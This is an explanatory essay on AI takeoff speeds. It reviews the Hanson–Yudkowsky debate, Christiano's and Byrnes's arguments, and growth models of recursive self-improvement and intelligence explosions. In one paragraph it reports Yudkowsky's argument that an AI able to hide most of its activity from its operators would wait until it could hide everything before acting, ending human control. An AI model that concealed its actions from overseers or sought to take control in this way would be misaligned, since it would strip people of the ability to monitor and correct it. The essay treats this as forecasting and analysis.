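Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that the local scenario "wasn't a zero probability scenario", but he thought Yudkowsky and others overestimated its likelihood. In the same interview he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because the excitement of the time reminded him of earlier AI booms. That forecast now looks much less likely to be right, but his objection does not depend on it, because a team with 1% of the world's research effort would have to outpace the other 99% whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2130.

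His largest exception is brain emulations, which he calls ems. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, since a copied brain with a serious fault may be unable to do any job. The first team to remove the last fault could therefore go quickly from having almost nothing to sell to having workers with the full range of human skills. Hanson described this as moving a lot of intelligence from humans to machines at once, rather than creating it, so the team would not have to invent thousands of modules. The same could happen with any other kind of AI that was nearly worthless until its last part was in place.

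## Could one breakthrough put a small team far ahead?

Progress is lumpy when most of it comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. A small team can't make thousands of small improvements faster than everyone else, but it might be the first to make one very large advance. Hanson's extreme case of lumpy progress is brain emulation.

In a simple model, two equally good teams work in isolation and make discoveries of equal size at random moments, at the same average rate. If each expects to make n discoveries in some period, the gap between them at the end is typically about √(2/n) of the progress each expected. If each expects two discoveries, the gap is as large as the expected progress. With 200 it is 10%, and with 20,000 it is 1%. Luck can therefore put one team far ahead when progress comes from a few large discoveries, but when it comes from many small ones, a team needs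 better people, more money or a private feedback loop to gain such a lead.

### How uneven is research?

Hanson thinks the main reason to expect one AI team to jump far ahead is that progress might be lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large advances. He reads the research on innovation as showing that most of the value comes from many small improvements, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons. In March 2018 he suggested using citations to check whether AI is another exception. Larger advances attract more citations, so if AI research is unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations.

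He took his baseline from an article in *Science* that month, which divided each paper's citations by the average for papers from the same discipline and year. The results for most disciplines fell on the same roughly lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve. Citations distributed this way can be very uneven. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.1, the top tenth of papers receive about 43% of all citations and the top hundredth about 11%. But even the most cited of 10,000 papers would get only about 33 times the average, or a third of one percent of the total.

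Hanson expected recent machine-learning papers to follow the usual curve and proposed this as a test, but he gave no separate figures for them. He also pointed out that if researchers cite a paper according to its rank in its field, whatever the size of the advance, every field will produce the same curve even if some are much lumpier than others. He thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

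A reader brought up the first atomic bomb. Many small improvements led to it, but each alone added nothing to the explosive yield because the bomb did not work. Together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. Citation counts would not show a jump like this, because they measure the separate contributions rather than what the finished product can do. Hanson's own exception for emulations follows the same pattern. How far ahead a small team could get depends on whether AI is this kind of product, and whether other teams already have most of the pieces when the small team finds the last one.

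### What did the Go programs show?

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the progress in Go confirmed what he had predicted in the debate. Hanson replied that a Go program is a single product, and that a small, secretive team can often improve one product a great deal. He argued that a nation's economy combines the work of so many teams that no single innovation changes it much, and that a nation would hurt itself if it stopped exchanging ideas with others. Hanson thought that an AI with human-level ability at nearly every task would be more like a nation than a product in the range of things it could do. He asked people who disagreed to show with data on software projects that some kind of AI software had larger and more general advances than other software.

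One of Hanson's readers had figures for Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 points in a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35 each, and many others had small effects. That looks like Hanson's pattern, even within one narrow product.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, was harder for Hanson to explain. It learned Go without seeing any human games and became superhuman within days by playing against itself. Yudkowsky emphasized that it played better because it didn't use centuries of human Go knowledge. He had understood Hanson to say that such accumulated knowledge would prevent an AI from advancing quickly. Yudkowsky added that the program had improved this fast without any recursive self-improvement, in which an AI does the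 research that makes it better at research.

Hanson compared the result to a large earthquake. He argued that seeing one should not much change anyone's estimate of how often they happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also said his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly without much human content. On a podcast with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson's answer was the citation test.

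The same laboratory built AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero for the same game, so they don't really count as two independent breakthroughs. Go also suits self-play unusually well, since its rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games against itself. But Yudkowsky showed that a large body of human skill can be of very little use to a machine with a better way of learning. In 2017 it was still an open question whether the same holds for skills outside games.

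### Why would slightly worse versions come first?

In *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made a more general case against sudden jumps. He argued that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still be extremely useful, so its makers would put it to work and the world would start changing before the better version arrived. The team that built the better version would then face rivals with nearly as good a system.

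The argument depends on competition. In a field where nobody is trying hard, an easy improvement can go unnoticed for years, and whoever finds it makes a large jump. When companies spend heavily to make their AI more useful, they should find such improvements early. Steam engines also improved gradually. The first ones were so weak and wasteful that people used them only to pump water, and it took many decades before they could move their own weight.

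Christiano turned his view into a prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that he expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. These predictions are about how fast AI changes the world, though, and one company could own the best system at every stage of a smooth rise.

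In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agreed that a weaker version of a system always exists first, just as Fermi's nuclear pile was almost critical before it was critical, but he denied that the weaker version must have nearly the same effect. A system with nineteen of the twenty insights it needs does not necessarily have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo added little to the AI technology it used, yet it broke the trend in Go. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's second program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, while the first AlphaFold was not. Yudkowsky also asked which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions.

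He gave further reasons why steady technical progress might have sudden effects. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Regulators may also keep a useful but imperfect AI off the market, so its abilities never show up in economic figures. He therefore expected the economy to grow at about its usual rate until a superintelligence suddenly ended human control.

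His examples are better evidence for sudden effects than for small teams. DeepMind was part of Google and had plenty of money and hardware when it built AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. Few companies had put comparable effort into Go before, so Go was the kind of neglected problem on which Christiano would expect a jump. Bitcoin is a better example of a tiny team with a large lead, but much of its value came from the people who adopted it, and nobody was investing billions in cryptocurrencies when it launched in 2009.

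They also disagreed about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Christiano's explanation was that evolution had not been selecting for science or technology. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares this to a company that forgets to set up a sales department, then suddenly sells millions of units when it does. Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design must still have been able to produce large gains, because evolution added only a modest number of genes. That seems right, but such a change would put one AI company ahead only if its competitors had overlooked it. The summary concludes that the comparison with chimpanzees should not be given much weight.

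### How did the 2008 predictions turn out?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) searched the debate from 2008 to 2013 for claims that later events could test. It counted a prediction against whoever made it if what happened would have surprised someone who believed it.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
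| Will AI come before brain emulations? | Probably | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, as weak evidence |
| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute (computing power)? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much less than a good architecture | Yes | Unclear |
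| How many insights does human-level AI need? | About ten, or even one or two | Thousands, most of them small | Leans towards Hanson |

The overall verdict was that Hanson had done a little better, though a reader who weighted the questions differently could call it a draw or a clear win for him. Several of the judgements are disputable.

Hanson's loss over Cyc probably counts against him more than one row of the comparison suggests. Douglas Lenat, who had built EURISKO, thought machines learned slowly because they lacked knowledge, so he started Cyc, in which people would enter knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read for itself. The company behind Cyc now says it contains 25 million logical statements. Hanson admired the project because it fitted his view of the mind as a large collection of separate parts. A reader of the comparison objected that this view would have led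 people to expect deep learning to fail. Language models acquired general abilities from one learning method, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

However, Hanson was right that human content would matter. Developers train language models on a large fraction of everything people have written. The technical report on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, credited 18 people for work on data, more than for work on the architecture. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also claims that the AI programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started. DeepMind's StarCraft program did, but OpenAI trained its Dota program through self-play, with some hand-written rules. So the most general systems needed human knowledge, but people did not have to enter it piece by piece, as Lenat had tried to.

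Readers also disputed the verdict on exchanging learned content. Researchers can sometimes combine two neural networks by averaging their learned numbers. This generally works only if the networks started from the same point and shared their early training, so it doesn't help two companies that trained their models separately. Other readers pointed out that one model can learn from another's output. Neither man's prediction was clearly right here. Methods spread between projects most easily, as Hanson expected. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, soon became the standard for language and then spread to speech and images.

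The conclusion about compute is better supported. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. Historians of the field usually date the deep-learning boom from AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012. Its main techniques were already known, but running them on graphics chips made it possible to train a much larger network in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000. By one measure cited in the comments, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 over the same years.

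One reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that if somebody had sent the full recipe for a small GPT model back to 2008, researchers could probably have had it working within a year, but that they would have needed many years if they had received only the chips and not the ideas. This may well be true, and it shows that compute was not enough by itself. But the reader assumed that the researchers would link graphics chips into a supercomputer or order specially made ones, and a small team in a basement could hardly have afforded either.

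Another commenter credited Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would arrive fairly soon and have a very general design, and Hanson with predicting that it would need a great deal of compute and capital and that large projects would sell their results to the world. This assessment fits the evidence better than the 2023 total. By late 2026 several companies had competing general systems on the market, and no small team had built one on a few computers. Hanson's points matter more to whether a single team could win, because an idea that anyone can learn about but few can afford to use favors companies that are already large.

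### Do large advances need large computers?

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, mostly during 2022. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses this figure in his essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). A commenter on the essay put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations in 2025 at about $200,000. At that price, a training run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $13 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and the cost of serving customers. Developers have since trained larger models.

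In principle, better algorithms could let a small team do the same work with much less compute. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of three or four every year. If one team found several years of such progress at once, it could match a rival with many times its hardware. So it matters whether these gains come from many small ideas or a few large ones.

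Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined how much known innovations contributed to a previously estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small models, one or more at a time, and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested explained less than a 10-fold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the remaining known innovations explained less than another 10-fold gain. Together, these multiply to less than a 100-fold gain, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

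They attribute this to innovations that help more as compute grows. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the same research group, such innovations produced most of the efficiency gains of the past decade. Suppose a new method is as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁵ operations, it is 128 times as efficient. For a team with a thousandth of that compute, it is only 16 times as efficient.

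This finding partly supports Yudkowsky, because it means a few ideas can account for most of the progress in algorithms. But the owners of the largest computers get the most out of these ideas. A small team might invent one without seeing how good it is, because its tests would be too small to show the full gain. The experiments behind the finding were also small, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats it as only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones. Still, the finding makes a breakthrough in today's kind of AI less promising for a team without much hardware. Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from a different kind of AI.

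### Byrnes and the undiscovered method

Byrnes defends most of Yudkowsky's basement story, though he thinks the AI could become superhuman without recursive self-improvement. He expects language models to fail at some things no matter how large they get. His example is writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue, all without human help. He argues that some learning method must be able to do this because people can, and he believes it is a fairly simple one that nobody has discovered yet.

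Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it is more or less one learning method repeated across 100 million units. Like Yudkowsky, he argues that the design can't be very complicated, because the genome is small and the evolutionary step from chimpanzees to people was short. Yet billions of people with brains of this design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned any of them into a program that does anything comparable. He takes this to mean the main idea is still missing.

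Christiano would ask why such a valuable idea is still undiscovered when companies are spending billions on AI. Besides overlooked inventions, Byrnes points to hard problems that may have simple answers. The Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, carries a million-dollar prize, and its proof may turn out to be elegant. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. These examples show that a simple answer can be hard to find, but not that one exists for AI. Byrnes relies on the brain as evidence for that.

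Byrnes attaches numbers to his view, which makes it easier to examine than most versions of the basement story:

- He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a system with human-level ability from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into the language models of 2022. With GPT-4 as the benchmark, that is 2 × 10²² operations, which would have cost about $13,000 at the 2025 price.
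- He expects zero to 30 person-years of research between the first clearly impressive version and a superhuman one. The authors of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, assumed millions.
- He expects this step to take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points in the same week.
- He puts the arrival of the method at probably 5 to 25 years after 2025, and says that nobody really knows.

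A researcher with one GPU might need many months for a training run. Byrnes expects real teams to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia chips for AI data centers, and finish one in a couple of weeks.

He expects such a short final step because of how the system would learn. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human text, but he thinks imitation reaches its limit near existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, and he doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same. A system that had to reach human understanding this way would look unimpressive for a long time, but the same way of learning could then take it further with little more than extra training.

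After that, Byrnes sees plenty of room for improvement. Developers could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster, make copies and combine what the copies learn. If they got stuck, they could look for solutions in about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. An AI that was good at AI research would speed up progress further, but Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on this, because by the time an AI is that good at research, the same general ability will make it good at everything else.

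But a method that needs so little compute is easy to copy. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system from scratch once they know the method. He also expects the method to grow out of openly published research, with small test programs that anyone can download. A team could get far ahead only if it completed the last steps privately, before others saw that the approach worked. Byrnes thinks this is likely because hardly anyone will be paying attention. If he is right that the final step takes less than two years, a rival would have little time to notice and catch up.

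A large company that did find out in time would also have the advantage of more chips. If a few chips are enough to reach human level, a company with tens of thousands could immediately train a much larger version or run far more copies. To stay ahead, the inventors would have to hide the method or grow very quickly themselves. So Byrnes's argument makes a breakthrough by a small team much more plausible than the record of language models does, but it does not by itself show that the team would keep its lead.

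### Would it really happen so suddenly?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes in the comments on his essay. He thinks a worse version of the new method will come first, as Christiano would predict, and that developers will probably combine it with language models. He also thinks it will become useful on large computer clusters before anyone makes it efficient enough for a single gaming graphics card. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence. The world would then have more warning, and the companies with the clusters would reach these capabilities first.

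He does not think a simple core idea implies a short development. In his view, the core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, yet researchers needed many years to get from that idea to today's systems. Byrnes partly answers this in his later work on language models, arguing that people exaggerate the long series of small improvements, and that where it is real, it comes from these models' dependence on data and compute. The results of Gundlach and colleagues fit the first claim, since most of the small improvements they tested added little. Nobody has a brain-like method yet, so it is unknown whether one would avoid the same dependence.

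Greenblatt also examined the comparison with AlphaZero, measuring skill in standard deviations above the median player. In the data he looked at, Go programs like AlphaZero gained about two to four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute. A skilled player might be two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. He estimated that going from the first level to the second would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AIs that are close to the best humans at work in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

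A team with ten chips could not suddenly multiply its compute by 38,000, or even by 300. A large company might manage a 300-fold increase quickly by switching its existing data centers to the new method. Byrnes could answer that most of the gain will come from better algorithms, not more compute. Greenblatt doubts this. He expects the first systems of this type to need perhaps a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and thinks that removing this inefficiency will take a while.

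They also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could add human examples to a brain-like system to make it useful earlier, which would spread its rise over a longer time. Byrnes replied that a person who hears a strange remark asks what it means instead of learning to repeat it, and that a built-in habit of copying would hinder understanding. Greenblatt accepted that brains may not learn by imitation but saw no reason why engineers couldn't find some use for the data. His point seems stronger because companies would have a large financial reason to try, but they might not succeed before somebody completes a version without human examples.

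A further objection is that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so if the brain depends on twenty separate innovations, a machine with ten of them should already be worth something. Another reader disagreed and gave the example of copying a modern steam engine one piece at a time. Inventors developed the engine through many cruder versions that worked, but the copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place. In a related reply, Byrnes said that a partial copy of the cortex might do a few things, but probably nothing that existing AI could not do better, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly finished.

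Some readers doubted that any idea is missing. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets. The same reader noted that several newer network designs perform about as well as transformers but not much better, and took this as a sign that scale matters more than design. Another reader replied that all these designs might instead lack the same thing.

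Greenblatt thought there was about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. This assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back, and he said he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. Byrnes's forecast allows up to two years, so it could come true even if this narrower scenario does not. Greenblatt gave a 10% chance that a team of any size would make a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He thought people working on AI safety tended to underrate this possibility.

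### What would count as early evidence?

The clearest sign in Byrnes's favor would be a system that does something valuable that language models can't, with little hardware and without learning from large amounts of human text. For example, a group of artificial agents that invented a grammatical language of their own would show one of the abilities he thinks language models lack. A theory of the cortex that worked as a practical program would be even better evidence than that. Researchers could also compare how quickly different methods improve with more compute. A 2020 paper on scaling found that transformers and an older type of network did not follow the same curve.

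Byrnes's claims about language models are fairly easy to test. He said that no system based on one would ever found and run a billion-dollar business without human help, so a system that did would prove him wrong. Original discoveries in science or mathematics, if made without much human guidance, are also evidence that these models aren't limited to existing human knowledge. A clear stall in progress despite more compute and better training would support him. In 2025 he expected people to find out "quite soon" whether these models can become superintelligent.

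If language models succeed, a cheaper method could still exist, but a small team would be less likely to win with it. Companies would already have powerful AI systems that can do research, and these could search for the method or copy it quickly. Byrnes expects people to discover it using language models as ordinary research tools. If the models discover it themselves, the companies that run the most copies will have the best chance of getting it first.

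Early evidence against the hidden method is much harder to find. Byrnes expects it to look like a minor research topic until perhaps two years before superintelligence, so a lack of impressive results is only weak evidence against it. Greenblatt thinks the large investments in AI are some evidence, because people who expected gradual progress predicted them, while the basement story gave no reason to expect them. He would shift the odds against a sudden, local takeoff by a factor of about two, which would lower someone's confidence in one from 50% to 33%, or from 90% to 82%.

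People could learn more from how a new method arrives. If it first appears as an expensive addition to language models and several companies sell improving versions for years, Byrnes will have been wrong about the sudden jump, even if he was right that something was missing. If a little-known group produces a system that learns unfamiliar jobs by itself on a handful of chips, he may have been right about both. By his account, people would then have at most about two years to respond.

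## When does self-improvement speed up instead of fading?

A team without a decisive breakthrough could still pull ahead if its AI kept speeding up the team's research. Yudkowsky treats whether this loop speeds up or fades as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. Economists model it with a standard equation that weighs the extra research against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

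### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. For AI, let A be the quality of a team's software, such as how much useful work it gets out of each chip, and L the amount of research labour. Each year, A grows by c × L^λ × A^(1 − β), where c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves its software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

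AI changes where the labour comes from. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the team has a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The yearly gain in A then becomes k × A^p, where k is another constant and p = 1 + λ − β. The rest depends on whether p is below, at or above 1. If the first doubling of A takes one year, ten doublings (a 1,024-fold improvement) take the following times:

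| Exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | takes 1.41 times as long | about 75 years |
| 1 | takes equally long | 10 years |
| 1.5 | takes 0.71 times as long | about 3.3 years |

With p at 1.5, an unlimited number of doublings would in theory fit into about 3.4 years. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes imaginary chip engineers whose doubling time halves with every doubling, which means a p of 2. This requires a λ of 1 (no duplicated work) and a β of 0 (easy ideas never run out), and neither holds for real researchers.

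The number of researchers would also jump when AI first took over the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and that a researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. The chips could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

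If λ is 0.5, a workforce a thousand times as large makes progress about 32 times as fast, even before any feedback. The pace then keeps rising if the exponent p is above 1, and gradually falls back if p is below 1. Automation could therefore produce a burst of very fast progress even if the loop eventually fades.

Researchers use r for two different quantities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), uses it for the exponent p. Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research effort, the ratio λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, since p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values can differ a lot. If λ is 1 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 4 but p is only 1.75. The ratio is easier to picture, because it is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles once.

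### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers estimate the ratio r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this in 2025 for three subfields of AI, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought made their own estimate for computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues made one for computer chess. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these and others:

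| Field and source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above it.

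Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if the results of Ho and Whitfill held after full automation and nothing else slowed it down. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. They used 4.5 months for the first doubling because software progress currently halves the compute needed to train a given system about that often. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

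A λ of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. The usual version of the model limits λ to 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and the ratio r stays the same, β is 0.72 and the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. But if λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, p is 0.99 and progress slowly fades. So whether progress speeds up or fades can depend on which of r and β is kept fixed. Keeping r fixed is probably better because, as Tadepalli points out, the data determine the ratio more directly than they determine λ and β separately.

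The estimates of r may also be unreliable. Computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from more chips. This would make r too high for a team whose chips stay the same. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Counting authors can make r too high or too low, since it misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Economists have mostly tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, so it may not hold for millions of researchers working at once, because some problems have to be solved in order however many people are available.

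Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Davidson and Houlden accounted for these limits when they estimated how far a software intelligence explosion would go, meaning one that relies on better software with no additional chips. They gave about a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, more than three years of progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

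### How long does one round take?

Real AI improves in rounds, although the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. Researchers design a new system, train it, and only then use it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it matters more than most earlier models suggest.

If each round takes three months, there are four rounds in a year. Each round multiplies A by a finite number, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however much the gain per round increases. With a p of 2, A reaches infinity on a definite date in the continuous equation, but the same rule gives only extremely fast growth when rounds have a fixed length.

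A can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so the rounds have to shrink quickly enough. Rounds of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on all fit into two years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. Ord proved that A becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if the rounds shrink fast enough and the gains add up without limit. The gains can still get smaller from one round to the next.

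Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects A to become infinite, but his result shows what is likely to end the acceleration. The rounds can't get shorter forever, and once they stop shrinking, growth becomes exponential if each round improves A by a fixed percentage. He therefore expects an explosion to have several phases. Progress first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. It then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, continues at a steady but much higher rate, and finally levels off as the software approaches some limit.

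Training runs are the most obvious obstacle to shorter rounds because they can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly training the same model further, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Ord notes that some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions. But these loops improve a small part of the system and probably soon stop producing gains unless the model itself also improves. At the other extreme, developing a replacement for today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades.

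A minimum generation time still allows very fast progress. With four rounds a year, a team that doubles A each round improves it 16-fold in a year, and a team that increases it tenfold each round improves it 10,000-fold. Ord also points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

The generation time also makes it hard to recognize an explosion from early data. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many readers of the earlier models would conclude that it was heading for infinity. Ord shows that such a curve can accelerate forever without reaching it. Growth that has been slowing may also speed up later. He recommends that companies report how long their rounds take, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

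### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

A large workforce of AI researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely replace experiments with thought, for example by choosing more carefully which ideas to test. If σ is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs, a team that started with one unit of each could at most double its output by adding researchers alone, no matter how many it added.

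The condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ has to be larger than β, as before. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that staff and computing power are good substitutes, with a σ of 2.58.

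But AI models also grew, so a test at nearly full size needed more compute every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such tests a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, their estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values make no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments. A software intelligence explosion is therefore possible if raw computing power is the right measure, but very unlikely if the number of nearly full-size tests is.

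Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which they warn could make the result badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. A different ratio would not by itself change σ, but a ratio that shifted over the years would.

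The more optimistic result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to the threshold of 1 to tell which side it is on.

AI researchers might get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. A team that could trust tests at a thousandth of full size could run a thousand of them with the resources needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this does not change the condition for an explosion, so the AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large ones. This may be difficult, because Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only at large scale. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs. How much further such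 predictions can improve is the most important open question about experiments, and we can't answer it from the companies' past spending.

### Where else could the loop get stuck?

Developers may also run short of data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already use another method, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less, because checking an idea may take a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

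AI could get much better at improving AI without getting much better at other things, because self-improvement needs only the abilities that are useful for AI research. These may not include the ones that matter for running a company or developing a drug. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI also has to master protein design and molecular machinery.

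The loop may also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose an AI system depends on two procedures that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers know how to improve only one of them. Even if they eliminate that procedure's compute use, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, if a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, better use of the chip can at most double the code's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern because AI is likely to help with some parts of training much more than with others.

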